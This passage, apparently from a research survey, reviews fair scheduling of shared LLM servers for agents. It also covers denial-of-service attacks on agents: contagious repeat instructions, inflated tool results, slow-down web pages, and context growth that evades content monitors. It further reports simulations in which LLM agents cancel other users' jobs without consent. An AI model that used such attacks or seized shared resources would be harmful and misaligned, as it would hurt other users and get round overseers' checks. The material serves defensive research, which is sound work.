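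Bali and colleagues' scheduler, FairInference, limits delay directly. It estimates when each token would appear if the client had a fixed, equal slice of the server, adds a tolerance that the administrator chooses, and treats the resulting time as the token's deadline. The delay guarantee holds only up to a maximum rate of incoming prompts, so a server may still need a rate limit.

### Why fairness per request is not fairness per agent

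Suppose every request waits five seconds in the queue. Worker A makes 20 two-second calls, each of which depends on the result of the one before. A would need 40 seconds alone but takes 140, a slowdown of 3.5. Worker D makes a single 40-second call and takes 45 seconds, a slowdown of about 1.1. Equal waits per request therefore delay A by 100 seconds in total and D by five.

VTC compares clients instead of requests, but it still counts tokens, not accumulated delay. Jain, Mallick and colleagues criticize earlier fairness methods in *Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications* for ignoring that applications differ in token length and make several model calls per task. A client also may not be a single agent. If the whole example team uses one account, VTC can't distinguish A from D. If every agent has its own account, a job split among sub-agents still gets a larger share.

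Tokens are also an imperfect measure of what an agent takes from others. *Equinox* (2025) argues this even for independent single requests, since one client may send many short requests and another a few long ones, yet both have the same token total. It proposes separate counters for users' experience and for the server's resources.

### Justitia: charging for memory over time

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Justitia*, start from the observation that memory usually limits a model server before computation does. They charge each request for the cache space it occupies, added up over every decoding step. A request with *p* input tokens and *d* output tokens occupies *p* + 1 units at the first step, *p* + 2 at the next, and so on, for a total of about

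$$c = pd + \frac{d^2}{2}$$

With 2,000 input tokens, the formula gives 1.125 million units for a 500-token answer and 22.5 million for a 5,000-token answer, 20 times as much. Under VTC, the totals would be 3,000 and 12,000, only a fourfold difference. An agent's total is the sum over all its requests. The formula covers only the steps in which the model is generating text, so it excludes context that stays in memory during a tool call.

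Justitia works out the order in which agents would finish if they shared the server equally, then serves them in that order, giving each as much of the server as it can use. For example, two identical jobs that each need 10 minutes alone would both finish after 20 minutes under equal sharing. If they run one after the other, the first finishes after 10 minutes and the second still finishes after 20. In a test with two agents that merged documents, the average completion time fell from 210 to 166 seconds, and neither agent finished later.

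Justitia has to predict each agent's total resource use when the agent arrives. It does this with a small neural network for each type of agent, trained on 100 earlier runs. The predictions were off by 53% on average. A single larger network for all types was off by 452%, and its errors more than doubled the average completion time.

Justitia then uses a virtual clock, as fair queueing does. With a cache of *M* tokens and $N_t$ active agents, the clock *V* advances by $M/N_t$ per step, which is one agent's equal share of the cache. An agent that arrives at time $a_j$ with predicted cost $C_j$ gets the finish number $V(a_j) + C_j$, and the agent with the lowest number goes first.

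For example, suppose the cache holds 100,000 tokens and D arrives at an empty server with a job of 50 million units. A arrives 100 steps later with a job of 5 million. The clock then reads 10 million, so A's finish number is 15 million and D's is 50 million. Once a running request ends and frees enough memory, A's requests start before D's waiting requests. Later arrivals slow the clock but don't change the order of A and D, so the scheduler never has to recompute their numbers.

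Yang and colleagues proved a limit on how much later an agent can finish than under ideal equal sharing:

$$\text{delay} \le 2c_{max} + \frac{C_{max}}{M}$$

The last term is the time that the agent with the largest memory cost would need with the whole cache to itself. The paper defines $c_{max}$ as the memory cost of the largest single request, but its proof uses $c_{max}$ as the longest time a single request can run, which makes the units agree. If no request runs longer than a minute and the largest agent would need the whole cache for ten minutes, the limit is 12 minutes.

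This limit depends on the size of the largest competing agent but not on the number of agents. If D's job can grow without bound, so can A's permitted delay. The guarantee therefore needs a cap on what one user may request, as Millen's operating-system model does. The finish order in the proof also depends on knowing each job's resource use correctly, whereas the real scheduler can only predict it.

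In an experiment with 300 agents of nine types, agents finished 57.5% sooner on average under the tested scheduler than under VTC, and 92% finished no later. The worst-affected agent took 26% longer. When a stream of small agents competed with one large agent, the tested scheduler limited the large agent's delay, whereas a scheduler that always favoured the least remaining work kept postponing the large agent.

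### Cache reuse against fairness

When agents' contexts stay in memory during tool calls, a scheduler that favors those agents avoids repeating work, but other agents may wait a long time. A scheduler that makes agents take strict turns keeps removing contexts that the server will soon need again. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving*, attribute VTC's poor performance to these removals, because VTC ignores which requests share an already processed beginning. Their scheduler, DLPM, takes these shared beginnings into account.

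*Towards Fair Resource Sharing* reports measurements of the opposite problem. It uses normalized slowdown, in which 1 means that an agent got exactly its fair share and higher values mean that it fell behind. In a test with 100 coding agents, 18 of them active at a time, keeping contexts in memory during tool calls lowered the median slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0 but raised the 99th percentile from 6.6 to 10.7, meaning that a few agents waited much longer.

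Continuum, a scheduler that keeps contexts for as long as they are estimated to be useful, showed the same pattern more strongly. On two sets of recorded agent sessions, it reached up to 1.5 and 3.5 times the throughput (work completed per unit of time) of a server that handled requests in order of arrival. But as more agents ran at once, its 99th-percentile normalized slowdown rose from 2.7 to 22.9 on one set and from 3.5 to 25.5 on the other.

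A misbehaving agent could exploit this preference for contexts in memory by making frequent calls with a very long context, though the agents in these tests were ordinary coding agents. FairInference limits the risk by reserving part of the cache for each client. It reserves the amount that the server could not restore within the permitted delay, so a longer permitted delay means a smaller reservation. In one test, each client's equal share was 80,000 tokens and an ordinary client needed 50,000. With a permitted delay of one second, the server reserved 69,266 tokens, and the client's 99th-percentile wait for a first token was 65 milliseconds. With five seconds, it reserved only 19,562 tokens, other clients pushed out the ordinary client's context, and the wait rose to 379 milliseconds, still far below the permitted delay.

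### Duru: measuring each agent's delay

Duru, the scheduler proposed in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing*, tracks each agent's slowdown across all its model calls. For an agent *i*, this is

$$S_i = \frac{T_i^{shared} + T_i^{queue}}{T_i^{alone}}$$

where the terms are the time its requests ran on the shared server, the time they waited, and the time they would have needed alone. Tool calls don't count. For a root agent with sub-agents, Duru adds up the times of the whole group before dividing.

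A high slowdown may only mean that the server is busy. Normalized slowdown corrects for this by comparing each agent with an ideal server that gives every root agent an equal share. If *G* machines serve *N* root agents with unfinished requests, and root agent *r* has $k_r$ agents with unfinished requests, each of those agents should progress at a fraction

$$\rho = \min\left(1,\; \frac{G/N}{k_r}\right)$$

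of the speed it would have alone. Multiplying ρ by the time its requests were unfinished gives the work the agent was entitled to. Normalized slowdown, *U*, is that entitlement divided by the work it actually completed, both measured in seconds on an idle server. For a root agent with sub-agents, Duru again adds up the group.

Suppose four root agents share one machine for 150 seconds. Three work alone, and the fourth has three sub-agents. All seven agents have at least one unfinished request throughout.

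- One of the lone agents waits for 90 seconds and runs for 60, completing work that would take 30 seconds on an idle server. Its slowdown is 150/30 = 5. It was entitled to a quarter of the machine, or 37.5 seconds of work, so its normalized slowdown is 37.5/30 = 1.25.
- The group completes 60 seconds of work. Its four members spent 4 × 150 = 600 seconds waiting or running, so its slowdown is 600/60 = 10. Each member was entitled to a sixteenth of the machine, which again makes 37.5 seconds for the group. Its normalized slowdown is 37.5/60 = 0.625.

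The group's plain slowdown is twice the lone agent's, so the group looks worse off. But normalized slowdown shows that the group received 60% more than its share, while the lone agent received 20% less than its own. Starting more sub-agents would not have increased the share the group was entitled to.

Duru can't observe how long a call would have taken alone, so it estimates this from advance measurements on an idle server at various context lengths. For two of the models, the average error was below 2% and the largest was 4.2%. After each step, Duru updates an agent's score from the waiting time and completed work so far. Unlike Justitia, it doesn't need to predict how much work remains.

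The score steers both the router and the runtime:

- Each considers waiting agents in order of score, with those furthest behind first. If an agent's context doesn't fit in memory, a lower-priority agent that does fit may go ahead, so a single large request can't block the queue.
- If a waiting agent's score reaches a threshold, normally 1, the router admits it even though the memory budget is full. It then pauses agents that are waiting for tools until memory use is back within the budget.
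- A new agent has no completed work, so Duru uses the estimated cost of its next five processing steps. If these would take two seconds on an idle server and the agent is entitled to a quarter of a machine, its score reaches 1 after eight seconds of waiting.

A lower threshold helps delayed agents sooner but pushes more contexts out of memory. In the tests, very low thresholds reduced throughput and sometimes fairness.

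### What Duru achieved

The main tests used three models, Qwen3-Coder-30B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on servers with eight NVIDIA H100 or eight AMD MI300X GPUs. The workloads were recordings of real agent sessions: GitHub Copilot sessions from Microsoft's Azure cloud, Claude Code and Codex sessions from the TraceLab collection, and the AgentX collection. The agents' contexts together needed about 1.3 times the available GPU cache, so some agents always had to wait or lose their cached context.

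The competing runtimes scheduled requests in order of arrival, with Continuum, or with CacheWise, which favours requests that need little extra memory. The competing routers were NVIDIA Dynamo's cache-aware router, a version of VTC in the llm-d framework, and ThunderAgent, which limits how many agents' contexts are active at once. The reference was ThunderAgent with order-of-arrival queues.

Across 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, Duru cut 99th-percentile normalized slowdown relative to the reference by a geometric mean of 44.4% and by up to 79.5%. Throughput was between 91.8% and 127.4% of the reference. An agent could still be far behind its fair share after an average cut. If its slowdown under the reference were 10, for example, the cut would leave it at about 5.6.

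Fairness improved in 14 of the 15 combinations. It got worse with Qwen on the Azure sessions and H100 GPUs, because long prompts delayed queued requests and slowed decoding for requests running alongside them. Duru can change what runs next, but it can't stop a long prefill from disrupting the rest of the batch. An agent that keeps sending long new prompts would cause the same kind of interference.

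ThunderAgent reduced interference on the GPUs by keeping agents out, but this moved delay to the router, where its most delayed agents spent most of their time waiting. When Duru's router and runtime rules were tested separately, the runtime rules did little for TraceLab and AgentX, where most of the waiting took place before admission. An overseer that measures delay only on the GPUs would miss this waiting.

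In a simulated 48-hour replay of the Azure sessions, the number of GPUs could grow with demand. Under Duru, 97.4% of tasks finished their model calls within five times the standalone time, compared with 93.4% under Dynamo and 70.2% under llm-d. Duru used 76 GPUs on average, and Dynamo used 89. If a misbehaving agent floods such a system with requests, the system may rent more GPUs, which would raise costs instead of causing delays.

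### Has anyone tested an agent that tries to gain share?

None of the tests of VTC, FairInference, Justitia or Duru included an agent that tried to gain a larger share by adapting to the scheduler. The disruptive clients in the VTC and FairInference tests sent heavy traffic on a fixed schedule. Justitia's tests included a very large agent and random errors in predicted resource use, and Duru's used recordings of ordinary work. The results are therefore good evidence about an agent stuck in a loop, which also sends heavy traffic without regard to the scheduler, but weaker evidence about a compromised agent or one that treats the others as obstacles.

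When Yang and colleagues multiplied or divided the estimates of resource use by random factors of up to three, the average completion time rose by only 9.5%. This result is a poor guide to the effect of deliberate errors, because random errors help different agents at different times, while an agent that could always make its own work look small would keep the advantage.

*Jumping the Line* (Dai, Shahout and Sharif, 2026) showed that this can happen with another scheduler, TRAIL, which predicts the length of each answer and favours short ones. By misleading the predictor, a requester made its own requests finish up to 1.53 times as fast on average. Part of the gain came from doing less work, because the answers became somewhat shorter, and they were often worse. The attack also required full access to the model and the predictor. Rounding predictions up to coarse intervals partly defended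 against it. The widest intervals reduced the attacker's speed-up from 1.42 to 1.25 times and the 95th-percentile slowdown of other users' requests from 1.43 to 1.13 times.

Justitia also relies on predictions made from an agent's input, so it may have a similar weakness, although its predictor works differently and nobody has tested it this way. Duru doesn't predict answer lengths, so it doesn't have this particular weakness.

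Duru also gives everything under one root agent a single score, so when D uses too much, requests from both D and its teammate A lose priority. If the framework let D start new root tasks, each could trigger the admission exception after a short wait. Enough of them might repeatedly force other agents' contexts out of memory, and in Duru's own tests, throughput and fairness both got worse when this happened.

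## Experiments with deliberately disruptive inputs

The disruptive clients in the scheduler tests sent heavy traffic. Security researchers have instead designed messages, tool results and web pages that make an agent waste resources while it still appears to work normally. Most of their experiments measured only the effect on the agent that received the input. A few also measured the effect on other agents or on other users of the same model server, and these are the most relevant to monopolization.

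### Messages that agents repeat and pass on

In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested instructions that make an agent repeat itself and pass the same instruction to its neighbours. The instructions look harmless, but an agent that follows one stops doing its own task. If worker D followed such an instruction, the manager would receive it next and might pass it on to A, B and C.

The main measure in these experiments is the share of agents blocked. An agent counts as blocked if, from some turn onwards, it produces only the response the instruction demands. If *b* agents in a team of *n* are blocked, the share is *b*/*n*. Unlike a token count, this directly measures harm to other agents. It also includes the agent that first received the instruction, so one blocked agent is 33% of a team of three but only 10% of a team of ten.

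For comparison, the researchers used a simpler instruction from earlier work, which also asks agents to repeat themselves and involve others. The table gives averages over four models. The team-size rows also average over two open-source orchestration frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, in which every agent could read every message. In the network-shape rows, agents could reach only the neighbours they were linked to.

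| Team | Blocked by contagious instruction | Blocked by simple instruction | Turns until the contagious instruction peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | 83.8% | 79.6% | 1.6 |
| 5 agents | 81.0% | 72.5% | 1.8 |
| 10 agents | 67.9% | 47.4% | 1.9 |
| Chain | 82.5% | 45.0% | 6.0 |
| Ring | 88.7% | 53.8% | 4.9 |
| Tree | 77.9% | 45.8% | 5.9 |
| Star | 94.6% | 77.9% | 3.9 |
| Random links | 72.1% | 45.8% | 6.2 |

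In teams of three, the contagious instruction had little advantage. Across the eight combinations of model and framework, the simple instruction matched it in two and did better in two. Those last two both used Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the simple instruction blocking 73% of agents and the contagious one 63% or 70%, depending on the framework. In teams of ten, the contagious instruction blocked more agents in all eight combinations, though in one the difference was only 54% to 53%. The paper's introduction gives an average success rate of 85% for the two frameworks, but the 24 team-size results average 77.5%.

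In the network tests, the simple instruction never spread beyond the direct neighbours of the agent that first received it, but it still blocked 78% of the agents in a star, where one central agent is linked to each of the others. The contagious instruction spread further and faster in stars than in any other shape. The example team is a star with the manager at the centre. A manager that passes on whatever it receives can't catch workers' errors as the managers in *From Thinker to Society* did.

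Zhou and colleagues do not report whether the frameworks' own limits on the number of turns were active. Such a limit would end the loop, but perhaps too late to save the team's work. Even in the slowest case, with GPT-4 agents arranged in a tree, the instruction reached its peak after 7.6 turns on average, so a ten-turn limit would have taken effect after most of the spread. In a separate test with six agents in free conversation, the contagious instruction blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns.

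The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-7B, all several generations old by late 2026. The results depend on how readily a model follows instructions from another agent, and that may have changed since.

Content checks gave the contagious instruction low danger scores. On a scale from 0 (safest) to 1 (most dangerous), six models scored it between 0.004 and 0.13 when they checked the text alone, and the simple instruction between 0.08 and 0.33. A monitor that read the agents' conversation scored the contagious instruction between 0.07 and 0.23 and the simple one between 0.42 and 0.79. The contagious instruction was also almost indistinguishable from normal text in perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model.

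These checks were a poor fit because they covered violence, pornography and other safety hazards, and pointless repetition is not obviously any of these. Normal conversations scored about 0.005 on the monitor, so an alarm threshold of 0.05 would have separated them from the disruptive ones in the reported scores for all six models. Whether that threshold would work in practice depends on how often normal conversations score above it, which the paper does not report. Zhou and colleagues suggest monitoring resource use instead of content.

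### Tools and web pages that prolong a task

A tool server can waste an agent's resources and still let it complete its task. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered the text that tool servers send to agents but left the functions and the final results unchanged. The agents made long series of wordy tool calls before they got the result they needed. The tests covered six models and 464 queries from two collections of tool-use tasks, ToolBench and BFCL, and ran in a simulator with placeholder results.

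The largest increase was 658-fold. On the BFCL tasks, Mistral Large averaged 57,255 output tokens per query under attack, compared with 87 with an honest server. The ratio is large in large part because the baseline was small. Seed-32B produced more tokens under attack on the ToolBench tasks, 85,037, but its increase was only 65.5-fold because its baseline was 1,298. At the same price per token, the attack on Seed-32B would cost more.

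Depending on the model and the tasks, the attack succeeded and the agent still answered correctly in 76% to 96% of queries, compared with 84% to 100% answered correctly with honest servers. An overseer who checks only the final answers would therefore notice little. Models that judged whole session records flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, again because they screened for unsafe content.

Caps on tokens per session and on the number of tool calls limited how much the attack could consume but did not stop it, because agents tended to use up whatever the cap allowed and often still finished the task. The caps are still valuable to an operator because they limit the loss from any one session. But a cap high enough for the hardest legitimate task also lets an attack drive an easy task up to the same limit.

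Web pages can cause similar delays by setting off long, irrelevant reasoning in the agents that open them. In *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a shopping agent running Llama-3.1-70B that opened such pages took 325 seconds instead of 30 and produced 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens, while its accuracy stayed at about 95%. Agents that handled email or operated a computer slowed down about as much.

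These delays occur only if an agent opens the page. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model whose internals the researchers could not inspect, the shopping agent opened it in up to 58% of tests, and the content then took effect in 82%. Li and colleagues multiply the two rates to get a success rate of about 48%. Their experiment included only the attacked agent, but in a team, a worker waiting for that agent's answer would lose the same five minutes.

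### Why retained results make the input grow with the square of the number of calls

An agent's input can become expensive even when each tool result is short, because the orchestration framework sends the whole conversation with every model call and the provider bills for earlier results again each time. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies how an attacker can exploit this.

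Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T* tokens. The first model call has *P* input tokens, the second has *P* + *T*, the third has *P* + 2*T*, and call number *N* has *P* + (*N* − 1)*T*. Over all *N* calls, the provider bills for the starting prompt *N* times. It bills for tool results 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1) times, which adds up to *N*(*N* − 1)/2. The total input is

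$$NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

If an agent starts with a 2,000-token prompt and makes 20 calls that each return a 1,000-token result, the starting prompt contributes 20 × 2,000 = 40,000 tokens. Each call also resends all earlier results, which adds (0 + 1 + ... + 19) × 1,000 = 190,000 tokens, for a total of 230,000. The last prompt is 21,000 tokens long, so an overseer who checks only the conversation's current length would miss most of the agent's token use.

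If the agent makes 40 calls instead of 20, the total rises to 860,000 tokens, almost four times as much. If it still makes 20 calls but the results are twice as long, the total is 420,000, less than twice as much. Earlier results add more tokens because more of the later calls include them. In the original case, the first result appears in 19 later calls and adds 19,000 tokens, while the 19th appears in one and adds 1,000.

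An ordinary agent that retries a failing test 40 times follows the same curve, with no attacker involved. The formula understates the growth because it leaves out the agent's own messages, which also accumulate. Many providers charge less for input they have recently processed, but this discount doesn't reduce the number of tokens.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a small experiment. An agent running GPT-5.5 searched a three-page document with a tool that added 400 tokens of padding to some results. When only the first result contained padding, the next three model calls had 404, 407 and 404 more input tokens than normal. When every result contained it, the excess grew from 404 to 812 and then 1,214. When the framework removed the padding before the next call, the excess disappeared. The agent found the right answer in all eight sessions. Two sessions had unexplained jumps in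 their token counts, so the usage comparison includes only the other six.

### How large the increase was

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker controls the results of a tool the operator has already approved. They ran 243 sessions with models from six families, 208 with one of six versions of the attack and 35 without it. For each session, they divided the total input tokens by the input tokens of the first call.

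The highest ratio was 14,293, in a session with Mistral Large. For the same version of the attack, the median was 4,337 with Mistral Large but 40 with Llama-3.3-70B, whose sessions all ended within two turns.

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean high token use. The 20-call job above has a ratio of 230,000/2,000 = 115 without an attack. If it had started from a 200-token prompt, it would have used fewer tokens (194,000) but had a ratio of 970. The highest ratio among the sessions without an attack was 209.

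Costs at list prices are easier to interpret. Of the 69 attacked sessions for which the researchers had prices, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of the nine sessions without an attack cost $0.025, so the ratio between the two maximums is 136, still large but far below 14,293. This comparison is also imperfect because the agents without an attack had a different task.

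The number of calls affects cost more than the amount of padding in each result. In a separate comparison on two providers, every session had exactly four turns, with or without an attack. The attacks raised the cost by at most 31%, and one version lowered it by 12% on one provider. The very large increases came from agents that kept calling the tool. Zhang and colleagues' records of the 243 sessions don't include the maximum number of turns, so it is unclear how much of the increase a normal turn limit would have prevented.

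All these figures describe the victim's cost, and none of the sessions included a second agent that could have lost anything. In the example team, a single $3.40 session would use about a third of a $10 prepaid account.

### Four limits before a result re-enters the context

Zhang and colleagues also built a defence, which runs in the framework and checks four limits before a tool result enters the next model call. These are its moderate settings:

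- Prompt size may not exceed 20,000 tokens in one turn or 50,000 in a session.
- The prompt may not grow by more than 10,000 tokens from one turn to the next. Smaller growth also triggers the limit if it exceeds both 2,000 tokens and three times the first prompt.
- The agent may call tools in at most five consecutive turns, with at most three calls per turn and 15 in total.
- Spending at list prices may not exceed $0.10.

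The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks under strict, moderate and relaxed settings, and the defence stopped all 41 under each setting. The growth limit was the most important part of the defence. Without it, the defence stopped five of the six versions of the attack two to four turns later, after they had cost 4.2 to 14.7 times as much.

A replay cannot show how an attacker would respond to the limits, so the researchers constructed seven more sequences, most of which kept the prompt's growth just low enough to avoid the growth limit. The other limits caught them. The highest cost was $0.105, which exceeded $0.10 because the defence acts between model calls and can't stop a call that is already running. The defence stopped 23 of 25 live attacks, and a provider's own limit on message size stopped the other two first.

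In a further live test, the defence blocked all ten attacks and let all 20 benign tasks finish, but these tasks had only four steps each, so they could not reach the limit of five consecutive turns. The moderate settings interrupted all 60 benign jobs of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. They would also interrupt the 20-call job in the worked example, whose prompt grows by only 1,000 tokens per call.

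A revised rule that accounts for context growth before limiting the number of turns solved this problem. It interrupted none of the 60 jobs, and the defence as a whole still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. However, the spending limit would have stopped seven of the jobs. In another test, agents finished 13 of 24 long tasks with a fixed limit of $0.10, and 22 when the framework could raise the limit to $0.16 after checking their progress. The extra money alone could explain the difference, so the test doesn't show that checking progress helped.

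The growth limit would have triggered falsely in only two of 1,050 runs with ordinary tasks, both of which started from very short prompts.

The limits apply to each session separately. If D started 90 sub-agents, each with its own session, together they could spend about $9 without any of them exceeding its limit, unless their spending also counted against a budget the root agent had passed down. The defence also works only if the framework's developer installs it. When Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python software, the maintainers replied that limiting what goes back to the model is the application's job. Few of the public tool servers audited in the paper had comparable limits in their code either.

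### Compressing old results or deleting them

Limits stop an agent that has already accumulated too much, but a framework can also slow the accumulation by shortening or removing old results. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on 12 tasks with two providers. One policy kept every result in full, one deleted all earlier results, and one replaced them with short lists of facts. A fixed program wrote these lists, so compression required no additional model calls.

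On tasks whose results repeated the important facts each time, keeping everything cost 22% to 36% more than deleting and 21% to 30% more than compressing. Compressing therefore saved nearly as much as deleting.

Deletion did badly on tasks in which each result contained a different fact the agent needed later. With deletion, agents finished only two of 12 such tasks with each provider. With compression, they finished ten with one provider and 11 with the other, about as many as when they kept everything. In the example team, if D has to add up figures from three database queries and the framework deletes the first two answers, D must either guess or run those two queries again, which uses more of the shared allowance.

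These tasks suited compression unusually well because agents had to add numbers, sort items or find the highest score, so a fixed program could identify which facts to keep. An error message from a failed build is harder to shorten because the important line may look like all the others. Compression also does not limit how often the agent calls the tool, so the researchers recommend combining it with the four limits.

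### Effects on other users of a shared server

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou and colleagues tested how their attack affects others by running a fixed, harmless workload on the same GPUs as the attacked agents and measuring how many tokens per second it processed. Its speed fell by 35% to 66%, depending on the model and the tasks, and by about half on average. An older attack that causes one long answer instead of a series of calls reduced the speed by at most 20%.

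Memory use on the server helps explain the difference. The attacked agents' stored context took up 35% to 74% of the GPU cache at its peak, compared with less than 1% in most normal runs, which left less room for other users. The server handled 25 queries at a time, so the halved speed is the combined effect of many attacked agents, and a single one would do less damage. The study doesn't report waiting times for individual users, which an overseer with an urgent request would need to know.

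*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect on a shared service, where ten or fewer disruptive requests a minute could cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal. The researchers ran the model server themselves and measured the throughput of the whole service, not that of individual honest clients. A scheduler based on the Virtual Token Counter, which interrupted long answers to let other requests run, kept the service working against one attacker but delayed legitimate long answers. The researchers warn that several attackers at once could still congest it, and one attacker with several accounts would count as several.

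*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes an attacker whose explicit goal is to slow down other users of a shared model server, and who may use several accounts to get around per-account rate limits. The attack assumes that the server admits requests in order of arrival, does not let a smaller request go ahead when the one in front doesn't fit in memory, and sets no per-customer memory quotas. These were the default settings in the tested version of vLLM, a widely used runtime. The paper acknowledges that fair queueing, caps on output length, strict quotas for each person or company, and letting smaller requests go ahead would each weaken the attack.

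## Simulations of agents sharing a limited resource without an attacker

Agents can deprive each other of a resource even when nobody has attacked them and each is working for its own user. Researchers study such conflicts in simulations, where they know the exact supply and can compare a group's result with the best possible one. The most detailed evidence on computing resources comes from *Worse Together*, in which Paliskara and colleagues had several users' agents share a token budget or a queue for testing code.

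### A token budget too small for everyone

In the token-budget setting, 4, 8 or 16 researchers each ask an agent to look after a set of overnight jobs on a shared cluster. Users describe how much their jobs matter, but no agent sees the numerical values used for scoring. A group's score is the value of the jobs it finished by morning, divided by the value of the best selection that the budget allowed. One of the 25 scenarios has four users with 92 jobs:

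| User | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the user tells the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 tests | 72 million | Evidence for Monday's launch review |
| Viktor | 10 experiments | 54 million | Needed for a paper, but later ones add less |
| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | Drop as many as necessary |
| Rosa | 1 build in two stages | 90 million | Friday would be fine |

The jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. All of them start automatically within 25 minutes. At their planned speeds they together use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget lasts just over five hours, while nearly every job needs 15 hours. If no agent intervenes, the tokens run out with almost nothing finished. A sensible plan would be to stop Omar's and Rosa's jobs at once and run all of Nadia's and five of Viktor's, which would use 99 million tokens.

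Paliskara and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- A coordinator is a single agent that receives every user's request.
- In a silent team, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can't send each other messages.
- In a messaging team, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can write to each other.

In all three, agents can see every job's owner and token use on a dashboard. The table gives average scores for two Claude models.

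| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Messaging team | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

Sonnet 5's coordinator also lost two thirds of the available value, so dividing the work among agents explains only part of the shortfall. The coordinator beat the messaging team in all 22 scenarios with usable data for Opus 5, and in 18 to 22 of 25 for each of the other four models. Rescoring the same runs with different job values, but the same order of priority, hardly changed these counts.

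Inaction was a large part of the problem. As messaging teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever tried to change a job fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Larger teams also started later and spent more on jobs that never finished, and a regression linked all three patterns to their lower scores. The simulation may have exaggerated the delays because its agents act one at a time on a shared clock, so when one agent chooses to wait an hour, the others can't act during that hour either.

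### Takeovers

Some agents responded to the shortage by stopping other users' jobs. Paliskara and colleagues count it as a takeover when an agent cancels another user's job, or cuts it to zero workers, without getting the owner's agreement first or telling the owner afterwards. In messaging teams, the GPT and Qwen models averaged 3.9 to 7.1 takeovers per run. Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59, and Opus 5 had none.

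The definition excludes much interference. Cutting a job from 50 workers to one does not count, nor does cancelling it and then telling the owner. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the owner had agreed, including in runs by Claude agents, and the researchers did not check its verdicts against human judgments. Judging errors probably can't explain the gap between zero and seven, but small differences between models are not reliable.

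Runs with takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. One likely reason is that demand far exceeded the budget, so some jobs had to stop. Another is a selection effect, because hardly any agent did anything in many large teams, while a run with a takeover must include at least one agent that acted. The comparison therefore doesn't show that taking over a job without consent works better than asking first.

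A takeover count is a poor measure of misbehaviour. Suppose Nadia's agent stops Rosa's build. The cluster's written policy lets any agent cancel any job, Rosa has said that Friday is fine for the build, and stopping it frees up to 90 million tokens for more urgent work. The fault is that nobody told Rosa, who had asked for a note if the build was dropped. Now suppose Omar's agent stops Nadia's tests to make room for routine checks. The policy permits this too, and each stoppage counts as one takeover, but this one loses the group its most important work.

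Gligor's definition of denial of service doesn't settle the matter either, because it depends on a promised waiting time and nobody had promised these users one. A scheduler that enforced shares would create such a promise. Without one, an overseer can still ask what the stopped job was worth, who gained from stopping it, and whether the owner found out in time to object. Paliskara and colleagues regard takeovers as undesirable for users despite the higher scores. That seems right when the owner gets no notice. Takeovers would be more dangerous if the stopped job were a monitoring program.

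### Measuring how evenly users fare

A group's score can be high although some users get nothing. To measure the spread, Paliskara and colleagues used an index that Jain, Chiu and Hawe proposed in 1984. If $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the fractions of their possible value that four users obtain, the index is

$$J = \frac{(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)^2}{4\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2 + x_4^2)}$$

The index equals 1 when all four users obtain the same percentage and 0.25 when only one obtains anything. If the users obtain 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, the sum is 2 and the sum of squares is 1.2, so the index is 2²/(4 × 1.2), or about 0.83.

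The index does not measure how much the users obtain in total, so four users who each obtain 10% also score a perfect 1. The sensible plan for Nadia and the others scores only about 0.5, because Nadia gets everything, Viktor gets about 82% of the value of his ten experiments from the first five, and Omar and Rosa get nothing. The researchers therefore also calculated the index of the best plan in each scenario as a reference. In the ten four-user scenarios, Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did.

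### A queue for testing code

In the second compute setting, machine time is scarce. Four users each want a faulty code change repaired and merged into a shared program before a release deadline. Every change must pass automated tests, which run on one or two machines, called runners, that the agents share. In the hardest scenario, the four changes need 130 minutes on a single runner and the deadline is 105 minutes away, so the best plan is to merge three and abandon the least important.

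Averaged over three scenarios, messaging teams merged 81% of the best plan's value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while coordinators merged 92% and 93%. With a single runner, the teams' shares fell to 65% and 55%, and the coordinators' share fell to 79% with both models.

The queue served changes in order of arrival, and the teams rarely arranged for the important ones to arrive early. For any two merged changes, the more valuable one went first in only 19–49% of cases, compared with 97–100% under a coordinator. An agent that quickly finishes a minor fix can therefore take the runner time that a security fix needs without breaking any rule, so looking for a rule violation would not help.

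### Adding a team lead

Paliskara and colleagues tried to fix the Claude messaging teams by adding a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version, only the lead could change jobs on the cluster. In the other, the lead gave advice and every agent kept its tools.

In the token-budget setting, both versions beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points depending on the version, instructions and size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources used, both versions beat even the coordinator with four and eight users, but not with sixteen. The lead therefore did not need sole control to improve results. The comparison with the coordinator is somewhat unfair, because every lead was told to put tokens where they did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.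 Errors at the model provider also removed more than half of Sonnet 5's runs from several of these comparisons.

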